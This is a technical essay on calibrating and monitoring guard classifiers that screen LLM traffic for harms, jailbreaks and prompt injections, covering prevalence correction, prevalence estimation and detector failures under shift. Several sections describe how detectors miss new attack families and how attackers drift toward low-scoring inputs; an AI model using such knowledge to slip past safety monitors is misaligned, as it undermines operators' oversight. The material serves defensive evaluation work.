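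Suppose two harms, A and B, never occur together. Each made up 25% of the training data, and the other half was harmless ("none"). In production, A's prevalence is 0.09% and B's is 0.01%. The weights are 0.0009/0.25 = 0.0036 for A, 0.0001/0.25 = 0.0004 for B and 0.999/0.5 = 1.998 for "none".

The first message has a probability of 0.8 for A and 0.2 for "none". Its new probability of harm is

0.8 × 0.0036 / (0.8 × 0.0036 + 0.2 × 1.998) = 0.72%.

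The second message has 0.8 for B and 0.2 for "none", and its new probability is 0.08%. An operator who adds up the harm scores and then applies a single shift gets 0.40% for both messages, because both have a combined score of 0.8 and the combined prevalence goes from 50% to 0.1%. That is too low for the first message and five times too high for the second.

Correcting each category separately has a different weakness, which shows up in a third message with 0.49 for A, 0.49 for B and 0.02 for "none":

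| Method | 0.8 for A | 0.8 for B | 0.49 for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact reweighting | 0.72% | 0.08% | 4.7% |
| Correct A and B separately, then add | 1.07% | 0.12% | 0.29% |
| Add, then correct once | 0.40% | 0.40% | 4.7% |

The classifier gives the third message a 98% probability of being harmful, split evenly between A and B. The single-category formula understates the evidence from A's score of 0.49 because it treats the remaining 0.51 as mostly the probability that the message is harmless, when nearly all of it is the probability of B. Correcting the categories separately therefore makes the result 16 times too low for the message that most deserves attention.

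For exclusive harms, we can write the exact result as a correction of the combined score u:

new odds of harm = u/(1 − u) × (q_1w_1 + … + q_nw_n)/w_none,

where q_i is the probability of harm i if the message is harmful. A single shift replaces each message's own q_i with the average mix of harms in the training data. It is therefore exact if all harms become rarer by the same factor, and also for messages, like the third one, whose mix happens to match the average. The two outputs of Qwen3Guard-Stream supply u and the q_i, as long as one category per message is a fair description.

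Correcting each category separately is also exact if the categories are independent given the message and the weight of each combination is a product of one factor per category. The large formula then splits into one logit shift for each category. Noisy-OR also assumes this independence, which is doubtful.

When categories overlap, the exact method needs a probability for every combination, which separate sigmoid scores don't provide. These probabilities are available from a language model that writes a list of category codes, since each list is a combination. In the earlier example, a model wrote "S1, S2" with probability 0.48, "S2" alone with 0.32 and "safe" with 0.20. Suppose these probabilities are calibrated, and the three combinations made up 10%, 20% and 70% of the training data but make up 0.02%, 0.10% and 99.88% of production traffic. The weights are then 0.002, 0.005 and 1.427.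 The new probabilities are 0.33% for both codes and 0.56% for S2 alone, which gives totals of 0.33% for S1 and 0.89% for S2. The any-category probability is also 0.89%, because S1 never occurs without S2 here.

The main obstacle is the number of combinations. An operator would need the production prevalence of each one, and even a single category's prevalence takes some effort to estimate. A workable compromise is to keep "none" and each single category as separate classes and group all messages with several labels into one additional class. Thirteen categories then need 15 weights instead of 8,192. This assumes that the mix of label combinations within the additional class stays the same, an assumption that matters less if few messages have several labels.

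### Recalibrate, correct, combine

All of these formulas assume that the old scores were correct probabilities on the old data. In *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019) point out that modern neural networks don't satisfy this assumption, and report strong results from calibrating first. The appendix of *Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach* (2026) notes that shifting the scores isn't enough if they were miscalibrated before the prevalence changed.

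Correcting for prevalence can turn a small calibration error into a large one. Shire and Kim fitted a temperature of 2.02 to DeBERTa-v3-FT. A temperature of 2 lowers a raw score of 0.999 to 0.969, a difference of three percentage points that would add little to an expected calibration error. After correction to a prevalence of 0.1%, the raw score becomes 50% and the recalibrated score becomes 3%.

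Temperature scaling has to come before the prevalence correction, because the temperature describes how overconfident the classifier was on the old data. Scaling divides the logit z by T and the correction adds c, so reversing the order gives (z + c)/T instead of z/T + c. In the example, correcting first shifts the raw logit of 6.91 to 0, and dividing 0 by 2 leaves the score at 50%.

Recalibration also changes the prevalence that the correction starts from. Suppose an operator takes a classifier trained on balanced data and fits Platt scaling on a labelled set in which 10% of messages are attacks. The recalibrated scores are probabilities for a prevalence of 10%, so the correction has to start from 10%. Starting from 50% would make the final odds one ninth of their correct value. If the labelled set is a random sample of production traffic, the scores need no further correction.

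An operator who uses a fixed rule such as noisy-OR or expected harm should correct the category scores before combining them, because each category's prevalence changes by its own factor. For the two scores of 0.30 and 0.10, correcting first and then applying noisy-OR gives 0.24%, which is exact if the two categories are independent. Applying noisy-OR first and then correcting the result for the drop in combined prevalence from 28% to 0.2% gives 0.30%. If the classifier is often sure that a message is harmful but unsure of the category, the operator should reweight label combinations instead, or correct a separate "unsafe" score.

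A learned combiner reverses the order of the last two steps. Logistic regression fits its constant to the scores it was trained on, so the constant would be wrong if the operator added a different number to each input. The operator should instead correct the output, starting from the prevalence of harmful messages in the fitting data. If the mix of harms has changed too, the operator can refit the combiner, weighting each labelled message by w(c) for its label combination. The new output then needs no correction, although a few messages from a category that has become relatively common may dominate the fit.

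An operator who sets a separate threshold for each category by counting false alarms can skip the correction, because it wouldn't change which messages are above each threshold.

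## Estimating prevalence in production

An operator can correct scores for a new prevalence only if it knows that prevalence. The most dependable way to estimate it is to label a random sample of production messages. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a sample of 10,000 messages contains about 10 attacks, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.05% to 0.18%. The odds implied by the corrected scores may therefore be wrong by a factor of about two.

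The precision of the estimate depends on the number of attacks in the sample. With k attacks, the relative standard error is about 1/√k. Narrowing the 95% interval to ±20% therefore takes about 96 attacks, or 96,000 labels if 1 message in 1,000 is an attack. For a rarer category, the sample may contain no attacks. If none of n labeled messages is an attack, the prevalence is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so 10,000 harmless messages put it below about 0.03%.

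These intervals assume the messages are independent. If one user's script sent six of the ten attacks, the real uncertainty is larger, because next week's traffic may not include that user. Bootstrapping over users instead of messages accounts for this.

Small labelling errors also distort the estimate substantially. If the labeller mistakes one harmless message in a thousand for an attack, 10,000 labels contain about ten false attacks as well as the ten real ones, and the estimate doubles. Rechecking every positive label removes most of these errors and takes little work, since there are only about twenty. Missed attacks are much harder to find because they could be anywhere among the other 9,980 messages.

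### Sampling more heavily from high scores

Most of the 10,000 labels go to messages that are obviously harmless. The operator can save effort by labelling a larger share of the messages with high scores and weighting the results back. If message i enters the sample with probability q_i, and y_i is 1 for an attack and 0 otherwise, the estimate for N messages is

(1/N) × (sum of y_i/q_i over the sampled messages).

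An attack with selection probability q_i = 0.01 counts as 100 attacks when sampled, but it is sampled only one time in a hundred, so on average it counts once. The estimate is therefore unbiased as long as every message has some chance of selection, even if bad scores make it less precise.

The first section's classifier has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. In a million messages containing 1,000 attacks, it flags 10,890 messages, including 900 attacks, and misses the other 100 attacks among the 989,110 unflagged messages. If the operator labels 5,000 messages from each group, each labelled message represents 2.2 messages in the flagged group and 198 in the unflagged group. The standard error of the prevalence estimate is then 0.014 percentage points, compared with 0.032 for a random sample of 10,000 messages.

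Nearly all of the remaining error comes from the missed attacks. The sample of 5,000 unflagged messages contains 0.5 attacks on average. In 60% of samples it contains none, and the estimate is about 0.09%. Each attack found there adds 0.02 percentage points. The best split therefore assigns about 7,700 of the 10,000 labels to unflagged messages, even though they will usually reveal at most one attack. If an operator labelled only flagged messages, the estimate would stay at about 0.09% regardless of the number of labels.

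Pinterest Engineering's *How Pinterest Built a Real‑Time Radar for Violative Content using AI* (2025) describes a system that samples from each day's views, using the risk scores of production models to choose which ones to examine and weighting the sample to keep the estimate unbiased. Pinterest had found that people seldom report some harms, so user reports miss them. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling*, combine such sampling with labels from a language model. This makes labels much cheaper, but the language model is itself a classifier with a false-positive rate, and weighting can't remove its errors.

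### Counting flags

It is tempting to skip the labels and use the share of messages that the guard classifier flags. With prevalence π, recall R and false-positive rate F, the expected flag rate is

flag rate = πR + (1 − π)F.

The first section's classifier flags 1.089% of inputs, about eleven times the true prevalence of 0.1%. False alarms make the count too high, and missed attacks make it too low. These errors cancel at only one prevalence, so a count that was right on the test data will be wrong once attacks become rarer.

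Researchers call the task of estimating a class's share of unlabelled data quantification. Schumacher, Strohmaier and Lemmerich (2021), in *A Comparative Evaluation of Quantification Methods*, describe the standard repair, the adjusted count. It assumes that R and F are the same in production as in testing and solves the equation for π:

π = (flag rate − F) / (R − F).

With a flag rate of 1.1%, a false-positive rate of 1.0% and a recall of 90%, the estimated prevalence is 0.1/89, or 0.11%. But if the false-positive rate is really 1.1%, the estimate is zero. If it is any higher, the estimate is negative and the operator has to round it up to zero.

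This means the adjusted count needs many labels when attacks are rare. To get the prevalence to within ±20%, the operator would have to know the false-positive rate to within 0.018 percentage points, which takes about 1.2 million labelled harmless messages. The random sample needed only 96,000 labels. The operator can't estimate the false-positive rate from unlabelled traffic, because the small gap between that traffic's flag rate and the false-positive rate is what the operator wants to measure. The adjusted count saves labels only if the false-positive rate stays the same long enough for the operator to reuse the estimate many times.

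A stricter threshold greatly reduces the number of labels needed. If it lowers recall to 50% and the false-positive rate to 0.01%, roughly 40,000 labeled harmless examples would be enough to estimate prevalence with the same precision. Recall then becomes the main concern, since an operator who assumes 50% when the classifier catches only 40% of attacks gets an estimate that is a fifth too low.

Schumacher and colleagues compared 24 quantification methods on 40 datasets and found that none was best overall. With two classes, Median Sweep and DyS were among the best. Median Sweep calculates the adjusted count at many thresholds and takes the median. DyS finds the mixture of attack scores and harmless scores that best matches the histogram of production scores. Another method in the comparison picks the threshold with the largest difference between recall and false-positive rate. This keeps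 the denominator of the adjusted count large, but when attacks are rare the error comes mainly from the numerator, so a threshold with very few false alarms is a better choice.

### The method of Saerens and colleagues

Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, estimate prevalence from the scores themselves, without a threshold. They were classifying land cover in satellite images, and the shares of forest, roads and farmland differed from map to map. Their procedure has four steps:

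1. Take the training prevalence as the first estimate.
2. Correct every score from the training prevalence to the current estimate.
3. Take the average of the corrected scores as the new estimate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

Step 2 is the logit shift from the last section, with the current estimate as the new prevalence. The procedure is a case of expectation-maximisation (EM), a general technique for data with missing parts, which here are the labels. Step 2 fills in the labels with probabilities, and step 3 picks the prevalence that fits those probabilities best. The observed messages never become less probable under the estimate from one round to the next.

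Suppose a classifier trained on balanced data gives only two scores, 0.99 and 0.01, and both were calibrated there. It then gives 0.99 to 99% of attacks and 1% of harmless messages. In traffic of 100,000 messages with 100 attacks, 1,098 messages score 0.99. The rounds go like this:

| Rounds completed | Estimated prevalence | Corrected value of a 0.99 score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 99% |
| 1 | 2.1% | 68% |
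| 2 | 0.76% | 43% |
| 3 | 0.48% | 32% |
| 5 | 0.29% | 23% |
| 20 | 0.12% | 11% |
| 50 | 0.10% | 9% |

The method converges slowly to the right answer. In an experiment with prevalences between 10% and 90%, Saerens and colleagues never needed more than five rounds. Here, five rounds leave the estimate almost three times too high, because towards the end each round removes only about 9% of the remaining error. An operator who stops when the estimate hardly changes between rounds may therefore stop far too early.

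There is a way around the slow rounds. Looking back in *The old EM algorithm for quantification learning*, Saerens and Decaestecker (2022) point out that the function being maximised is concave, so it has no false peaks. With a single category, the operator can simply search for the π that gives the largest value of

Σ ln[π p_k/π_old + (1 − π)(1 − p_k)/(1 − π_old)],

where p_k is the raw score of message k and π_old the training prevalence.

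They also warn that EM can get stuck at a solution that puts every message in one class, and that the method sometimes adjusts too much. They mention early stopping as a possible remedy, but when attacks are rare, stopping early would bring back the error shown in the table.

The method depends heavily on calibration. Suppose the classifier behaves as before but is overconfident, with logits twice as large as they should be, so its two scores are 0.9999 and 0.0001. The method then counts almost every high-scoring message as an attack and estimates a prevalence of 1.09%, eleven times the true value. A temperature of 2, fitted beforehand on labelled data, would have prevented this error.

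Calibrated scores don't remove the other weakness of the adjusted count. In the example with two scores, both methods give (1.098% − 1%)/(99% − 1%) = 0.1%. If the share of harmless production messages scoring 0.99 were 1.1% instead of 1%, both would give 0.2%.

Saerens and colleagues tested their method on artificial data, with a small neural network trained on equal numbers from two classes. They compared it with the confusion matrix method, which is the adjusted count for any number of classes:

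| True prevalence | EM estimate | Confusion matrix estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.7% | 18.1% |
| 20% | 21.4% | 24.2% |
| 50% | 49.2% | 49.0% |
| 90% | 85.6% | 80.9% |

EM did better at both ends, but both methods give estimates that are too close to the training prevalence of 50%. This did little harm to classification. At a true prevalence of 10%, correcting the scores with the EM estimate raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% that the true prevalence would have given. But when the true prevalence is 0.1%, an error of 4.7 percentage points is 47 times the true value.

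With fewer training examples, the network's probabilities got worse and so did the estimates, though only slightly. Shrinking the set of new messages from 1,000 to 100 made little difference at a prevalence of 20%. At 0.1%, however, a set of 100 would usually contain no attack.

The paper also gives a test for whether prevalence has changed. If it hasn't, twice the gain in log-likelihood from the old prevalence to the new estimate roughly follows a chi-squared distribution, with one degree of freedom for two classes. In ten runs at each prevalence, the test detected every real change and raised no false alarms at 50%. But the test assumes the scores are correct, so with millions of messages even slight miscalibration would look like a significant change.

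### A prevalence that keeps moving

A good prevalence estimate can go out of date quickly. Fawcett's *"In vivo" spam filtering* reports that the daily share of spam in Kristian Eide's mailbox ranged from 0.32 to 0.90 during a month in which he was testing spam filters. The odds that a message was spam varied by a factor of 19, so a message correctly scored at 0.50 on the day with the lowest share should have scored 0.95 on the day with the highest.

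Fawcett also combined one person's archive of spam from 2002 with another person's legitimate mail, and got weekly spam shares between about 0.67 and 0.99. No real mailbox received that mixture, but it illustrates why prevalence varies. Spammers and ordinary correspondents act independently, so the volumes of spam and legitimate mail rise and fall separately. Fawcett concludes that "No fixed prior will be correct", where "prior" means prevalence, and suggests averaging recent values, with progressively less weight on older ones.

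The more a running average of daily prevalence estimates smooths out noise, the more slowly it reacts to real changes. If today's estimate gets a weight of 10% and yesterday's average gets 90%, and one attacker's script raises the prevalence from 0.1% to 0.6%, the average rises to 0.15% on the first day and 0.36% after a week. A larger weight on today's estimate would make the average react faster, but with 10 attacks in a daily sample, the average would also vary more by chance.

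Hu and Barria (2025), in *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors*, adapt EM to a stream. Their method updates the estimate after each new item, so it needn't store old scores or go through them again. In its simplest form, an online update is

new estimate = (1 − γ) × old estimate + γ × corrected score of the new message,

where γ is a small step size. Hu and Barria add a prior distribution over the class shares, which steadies the estimate when data are scarce, and let the data adjust that distribution too. They prove that faster convergence costs accuracy. For rare attacks, the cost is high. With γ = 0.001, the estimate rests on roughly the last thousand messages, which contain about one attack. With γ = 0.00001, it rests on about a hundred, but a sudden campaign takes many thousands of messages to show.

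On two large image collections, the gap between estimated and true class shares, measured by KL divergence, was up to 12% smaller than with the best earlier methods, and up to 40% smaller with the version that processes all the data at once. Neither figure is strong evidence of how accurately the method would estimate the share of a class that makes up one item in a thousand.

In *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, Zhang and colleagues also update the prevalence one item at a time. They start with the items the classifier is most confident about and correct each score with the class shares found so far. They count only the top class of each item, so the exact probabilities matter less than in EM. The method beat EM on two sets of small images, but it has to sort a whole batch first, so it suits a daily batch better than a live stream. Counting top classes also works poorly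 when attacks are rare. In the example with two scores, all 1,098 high-scoring messages would get the same label, so the method could return 1.1% or 0% but not 0.1%.

### Several categories at once

A guard classifier with 13 categories needs 13 prevalence estimates, and estimating each one alone ignores how the categories are related. Every message with threatening harassment also contains harassment, so estimates of 0.08% for threatening harassment and 0.05% for harassment can't both be right. Other categories are more loosely related. If violence and threats usually rise together, a jump in only one of them may come from an increase in false alarms.

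Moreo, Francisco and Sebastiani (2022), in *Multi-Label Quantification*, use the links between categories both to classify and to correct the prevalence estimates. They replace separate classifiers with a joint one, whose second layer takes the first layer's scores for all categories as input. To correct the estimates, they draw many samples with known prevalences from labelled data, estimate the prevalences in each sample, and train a regression to map all the estimates together to the true values. The regression can learn, for instance, that a high estimate for one category usually means that the estimate for another is too low.

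The tests covered 15 datasets with 6 to 983 categories. The table shows the average error in percentage points for two base methods, EM and simple averaging of the scores. "Small" and "large" refer to how much the prevalences had changed since training.

| Base method and change | Each category alone | Joint classifier | Joint classifier and joint correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, small | 6.8 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
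| Average score, large | 10.1 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| EM, small | 8.4 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| EM, large | 9.6 | 5.6 | 4.6 |

Errors fell by at least a factor of four after small changes in prevalence and at least a factor of two after large ones. Most of the improvement came from the joint classifier. With average scores, the joint correction helped only when the prevalences had changed more.

Part of the gain probably comes from a weak baseline. In the dataset with 983 categories, a category applies to 1.9% of the items on average, yet averaging the separate scores gave estimates that were off by 14.2 points even after small changes. Estimating zero for every category would probably have been more accurate. The tuning procedure could give rare categories extra weight in training, which inflates their scores and may explain the large error.

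For a guard classifier, the remaining error of 1.6 points is sixteen times a prevalence of 0.1%. The test samples held only 100 items each, too few to represent such a prevalence. An operator could still use the links between categories to check a set of estimates from labelled samples.

### Rates that AI companies have published

An operator without any labels might start from another company's figures. Few companies publish them, and they count different things:

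| Company | What it counted | Unit | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Signs of psychosis or mania | Message | 0.01% |
| OpenAI | Signs of psychosis or mania | Weekly user | 0.07% |
| OpenAI | Signs of suicidal thoughts or intent | Message | 0.05% |
| OpenAI | Signs of suicide or self-harm | Weekly user | 0.15% |
| OpenAI | Signs of emotional dependence | Weekly user | 0.15% |
| Anthropic | Flags by its newer classifier system | Production traffic | 0.05% |
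| Anthropic | Contractor chats flagged as high-risk biology | Conversation | 0.0009% |

OpenAI's figures measure signs of distress in ChatGPT use, not the share of jailbreaks or prompt injections in ordinary traffic. heise's *ChatGPT*, a news report, gives the rate for psychosis and mania as a share of both users and messages. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* adds the user rates for the other categories and notes OpenAI's caution that the categories overlap. An operator therefore can't add the rates to get the share of users with any of these signs.

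The rate per user is seven times the rate per message for psychosis and mania, and three times for suicide and self-harm. One message is enough to count a user, so the user rate is usually higher, by a factor that depends on how the messages are spread across users. If the average user sent 21 messages a week (an invented number), each user counted for psychosis or mania would have sent about three such messages on average, and each user counted for suicide or self-harm about seven. A guard classifier that scores single messages should be calibrated with the message rate, because using the user rate for psychosis and mania would make its corrected odds seven times too high.

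The two Anthropic figures are flag rates, not prevalences. The last one comes from a review of contractors' chats that had bypassed the company's biology filters. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every human turn, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, 757 of them from Anthropic's own teams. Contractors and staff are not customers, and their work may include testing dangerous requests. At one false alarm per 100,000 chats, harmless conversations among the 133 million would have produced about 1,330 flags, more than the 1,197 reported.

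## When more than the prevalence changes

The prevalence correction is exact only under prior shift, which requires that for every message x,

P_new(x | attack) = P_old(x | attack) and P_new(x | harmless) = P_old(x | harmless).

Recall and the false-positive rate at a fixed threshold then carry over from the test data to production. If the distributions change too, Bayes' rule multiplies the corrected odds by two more factors:

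P_new(x | attack)/P_old(x | attack) × P_old(x | harmless)/P_new(x | harmless).

Under prior shift, both factors are 1. But suppose questions about password security are ten times as common among an operator's harmless messages as they were among the harmless training messages. For such a question, the second factor is 1/10, so the corrected odds of an attack are ten times too high, and the operator can't detect the error from the score.

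The assumption that only the prevalence changes can fail because harmless traffic differs from the harmless training data, because attackers do something new, or because the operator changes the policy that defines a category. The table shows how each change affects the first section's example of 100,000 messages, 100 of which are attacks.

| Change | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
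| None | 90% | 1.0% | 8.3% |
| A tenth of harmless messages now come from security engineers, and the classifier flags 21% of those | 90% | 3.0% | 2.9% |
| Half the attacks are of a new kind that the classifier misses | 45% | 1.0% | 4.3% |
| A wider policy makes 100 more messages harmful, and the classifier flags 5 of them | 47.5% | 1.0% | 8.7% |
| A narrower policy permits 40 of the 100 attacks, and the classifier flags 36 of those | 90% | 1.04% | 5.0% |

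New kinds of harmless traffic change the false-positive rate, and new kinds of attacks change recall. A policy change can affect either. Widening a category mostly lowers recall, while narrowing it turns correct flags into false alarms. The 36 extra false alarms would barely change a false-positive rate of 1%, but they would raise a rate of 0.05% to almost 0.09%.

### Harmless messages that look like attacks

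Shire and Kim designed PIDS-Bench to measure errors on harmless prompts as carefully as missed attacks. They trained three detectors on 27,093 prompts, kept all paraphrases of a prompt in the same part of the data, and fixed every threshold before testing. The benchmark has ordinary test data and five stress sets, one of which contains 1,472 hard benign messages, which are harmless but resemble attacks. Shire and Kim wrote 600 of these themselves, on themes such as security education and guardrail design. They picked the other 872 from public prompt collections by topic, without looking at what any detector flagged. Two annotators judged whether 200 sampled prompts were harmless and agreed on 199.

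These are the results at a threshold of 0.5:

| Detector | F1, ordinary test data | False positives, ordinary | False positives, public hard benign | False positives, written hard benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3-FT | 98.8% | 1.2% | 31.4% | 48.1% |
| DistilBERT | 98.3% | 2.5% | 46.1% | 48.4% |
| Word-frequency model | 96.6% | 5.1% | 46.2% | 33.2% |

For DeBERTa-v3-FT, the likelihood ratio of a flag is about 75 on ordinary test data but about 3 on the public hard benign messages. The detector also tended to give its false positives very high scores. In one training run, 32% of all hard benign messages scored 0.9 or more, 63% scored 0.1 or less, and few scored in between.

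Temperature scaling roughly halved the expected calibration error, from 1.14% to 0.52% for DeBERTa-v3-FT and to 0.49% for DistilBERT. The false-positive rates on the hard benign set stayed at 38.3% and 47.0%, because temperature scaling doesn't change decisions at a threshold of 0.5.

A map that also shifts the scores would only change the effective threshold, and no threshold gave any of the three detectors both an F1 of at least 95% and a false-positive rate of at most 10% on the public hard benign messages. The lowest false-positive rate DeBERTa-v3-FT could reach while keeping that F1 was 22.6% on average.

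Training on more harmless prompts reduced false positives much only on test prompts of a very similar style. Shire and Kim added 419 harmless training prompts with security language, in the style of the test prompts they had written. The false-positive rate of DeBERTa-v3-FT fell from 48.1% to 0.1% on their own test prompts, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on the public set. They didn't try adding prompts that resemble the public ones, so an operator who adds hard benign messages from its own traffic may do better.

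### Thresholds set on tidy prompts

A false-positive rate can rise several-fold even without such deliberately difficult messages. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested four detectors that look for jailbreaks in a language model's internal activity, plus a baseline that measures how unusual the text is. They ran each method on four language models. For each pairing of method and model, they set a threshold to flag 5% of prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, and then applied it to harmless prompts from real users.

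The MTK detector flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of the harmless prompts in ToxicChat, depending on the model. On WildChat, 19 of the 20 combinations had false-positive rates above 5%. Each threshold was set on only 200 Dolly prompts, so chance could produce rates of up to about 9%, but most combinations exceeded that. Setting MTK's threshold on an equally small sample of ToxicChat prompts gave a lower false-positive rate, so sample size doesn't explain the gap. A likely reason is that MTK had used other Dolly prompts as examples of harmless text, so it gave Dolly prompts unusually low scores.

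Setting the thresholds on ToxicChat brought MTK's false-positive rate back to between 3.2% and 5.4%. On Llama 2, however, its average recall on the same attacks, from twelve families, fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. The old threshold had achieved the higher recall but had also flagged 23.6% of harmless ToxicChat prompts.

Recall varies widely between attack families, which the average doesn't show. MTK caught 11.4% of one family on Llama 2, although its AUROC for that family was 0.942. The attacks it missed scored just below the threshold. Lowering the threshold slightly would have caught them all and raised the false-positive rate from 5.4% to 7.6%. With a stricter false-positive target of 1%, none of the four internal detectors had an average recall above 41.6% on any model.

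*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), a study of guardrails that compare texts for similarity, reports a similar failure with agents. During calibration, a threshold raised no alarms on 192 harmless replies. With new request templates and source formats, the same threshold flagged 7.8% of one model's replies and 35.9% of another's. Zero alarms in 192 replies is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.6%, so chance in calibration can't explain either figure. The templates and formats changed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

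### Holding out whole datasets

Most benchmarks can't reveal such changes, because they split each dataset between training and testing. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) compared this practice with a stricter test, in which the classifier is trained on all datasets except one and tested on the one left out. The study pooled 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious, and trained logistic regression on a language model's internal activations.

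On Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC was 0.996 with ordinary cross-validation and 0.912 with whole datasets held out. Across four models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points. A different classifier scored each held-out dataset, so some of the drop may come from pooling scores on slightly different scales. But the errors within single datasets also grew:

| Dataset | Measure | Same source in training | Dataset held out |
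|---|---|---|---|
| Enron e-mails, all harmless | False-positive rate | 0.8% | 17.4% |
| Mosscap, attempts to extract a password | Recall | 99.5% | 79.4% |

(The two columns use different samples of each dataset, so small differences between them would mean little.)

A classifier could do well on the ordinary test by recognising which dataset a prompt came from, because eleven of the datasets are either entirely malicious or entirely harmless. A separate classifier trained to identify a prompt's dataset was right 96.6% of the time. Fomin also broke the activations down into more interpretable features and checked how each feature's weight changed when one dataset was left out. Among the 50 features with the largest weights, 28% lost at least half their weight on Llama 3.1 8B, and 44% did on Gemma 3 27B. These shares depend on the cut-off, and other reasonable cut-offs give anything from 14%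 to 56% for Llama.

Still, deleting the dataset-dependent features changed the AUROC on Llama by only 0.1 points, because the classifier relied on other features instead. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that the deleted features cause the drop. Seven standard remedies, such as giving small datasets more weight, didn't close the gap either.

The threshold with the best F1 ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across held-out datasets. Prevalence explains part of this range. BIPIA, with a best threshold of 0.01, is 95% attacks, so the prevalence correction would raise its scores considerably. The deepset collection has the same best threshold but is only 37% attacks. That is below the training prevalence, so the correction would lower its scores, and no single threshold would suit both datasets after the correction.

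### Attacks of a new kind

A single detector's recall and false positive rate can also change separately. Shire and Kim tested DistilBERT on another stress set, made up of prompts from specialised fields. On prompts about code, it caught 43.5% of the attacks and flagged 2.9% of the harmless prompts. On legal prompts, it caught 99.2% of the attacks and flagged 25.4% of the harmless ones, although the false positive rate varied widely between training runs. An operator who saw only an average over fields wouldn't know whether to look for missed attacks or false positives in a given field.

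*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* tested detectors on three collections they hadn't seen in training. At a false-positive rate of 5%, a version of the language model RoBERTa, combined with hand-written rules for suspicious structures, caught 96.0% of attacks in familiar data, 58.8% in a new collection of harmful requests and 30.5% in a new collection of prompt injections. The first figure is rough because the familiar test data had only 40 harmless prompts, so a 5% rate means two prompts. The recall figures for new data are optimistic in one respect, because the study chose a threshold for each collection that gave a 5% false-positive rate, which an operator can't do before seeing labels.

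All these attacks came from fixed collections, but real attackers respond to filters. Someone whose message is blocked can try something else and keep whatever gets through, so the attacks in circulation shift towards those that the classifier scores low. Recall then falls while the false-positive rate stays the same. A prevalence correction can adjust for changes in volume, such as the daily swings in spam that Fawcett measured, but not for this change in the scores that attacks receive.

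The correction makes matters worse. If recall in the example drops from 90% to 45%, the number of flags falls from 1,089 to 1,044. That is within ordinary daily variation, so the operator may not notice the change. If it lasts long enough to show, an adjusted count that still uses a recall of 90% will estimate a prevalence of 0.05% instead of 0.1%. The operator would conclude that attacks had halved and lower every score accordingly.

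Adding examples of a new attack can help the classifier detect it, but sometimes makes it worse at detecting other attacks. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the 800 malicious examples that MTK uses for comparison with examples of a family it missed. On Llama 3, recall for that family rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average recall for the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, recall for the target family fell from 43.8% to 32.4%, and average recall for the others fell from 47.2% to 9.5%. An operator who updates a classifier after an incident should therefore retest it on all known attacks.

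### A changed policy

When an operator changes a policy, the correct labels can change while the messages and their scores stay the same. Developers of guard classifiers also change their categories. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) notes that the Llama Guard family moved from an early scheme of six categories to a standard list of thirteen hazards. A calibration map fitted under one scheme estimates the probability of a violation under that scheme, not under another scheme that defines a category of the same name differently.

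An operator can edit the policy of a guard that reads it from the prompt, but *SingGuard* (2026) warns that a new policy doesn't guarantee a new judgement. *LPG* (2026) tested this by deleting only the rules that a message violated, so that the correct answer became "safe". DynaGuard-8B, a guard built for custom policies, changed its verdict correctly in only 36% of cases. Qwen3-4B, a general model, did so in 64%, and in 82% when it reasoned first. *SafePyramid* (2026) tested ten frontier language models and five configurable guards on more complicated policies and found them far from reliable, especially when rules depended on each other or introduced new concepts.

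The remedy is to relabel the existing messages under the new rules and refit the thresholds and calibration maps. This takes less work than collecting new data, because labels can change only for messages that the edited rule might cover. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), a benchmark for image guards, stores detailed attributes of each image and computes the label from them with explicit rules, so relabelling for a new policy requires only new rules. An operator could store similar attributes for messages, such as whether a text contains a threat and whether it is fiction.

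### Labels that come only from flagged messages

The production labels available for updating a classifier are not a typical sample of messages, because reviewers mostly see what the system flags. Fraud detection has the same problem, which Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues studied with a payment company in *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2017).

The company's investigators phone the holders of the most suspicious cards and quickly find out which transactions were fraudulent. For other transactions, the company waits for customers to dispute charges, and after a certain time it treats all undisputed transactions as genuine. The recent labels therefore come mostly from the most suspicious cards, and only older transactions are completely labeled.

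The team simulated this process on more than 75 million online transactions, about 0.2% of them fraudulent. They assumed that investigators could check 100 cards a day and that all other labels arrived after a week. Every day, they retrained several classifiers on different sets of labels. These are the averages for the larger dataset, from 2014 and 2015:

| Labels used for training | Precision of alerts | AUROC |
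|---|---|---|
| Investigated cards only | 73% | 0.87 |
| Delayed labels only | 57% | 0.94 |
| Both, pooled in one classifier | 61% | 0.91 |
| Both, in two classifiers with averaged scores | 77% | 0.94 |
| All labels at once, without delay (impossible in practice) | 63% | 0.96 |

The classifier trained only on investigated cards was good at picking the day's most suspicious transactions but the worst at ranking all transactions. Its training data contained few ordinary purchases. Averaging its scores with those of a classifier trained on delayed labels gave the most precise alerts. The delay also reduced precision. Training on all labels from the latest week gave a precision of 63%, compared with 57% for a similar amount of data that was a week older, which suggests that transactions were changing from week to week.

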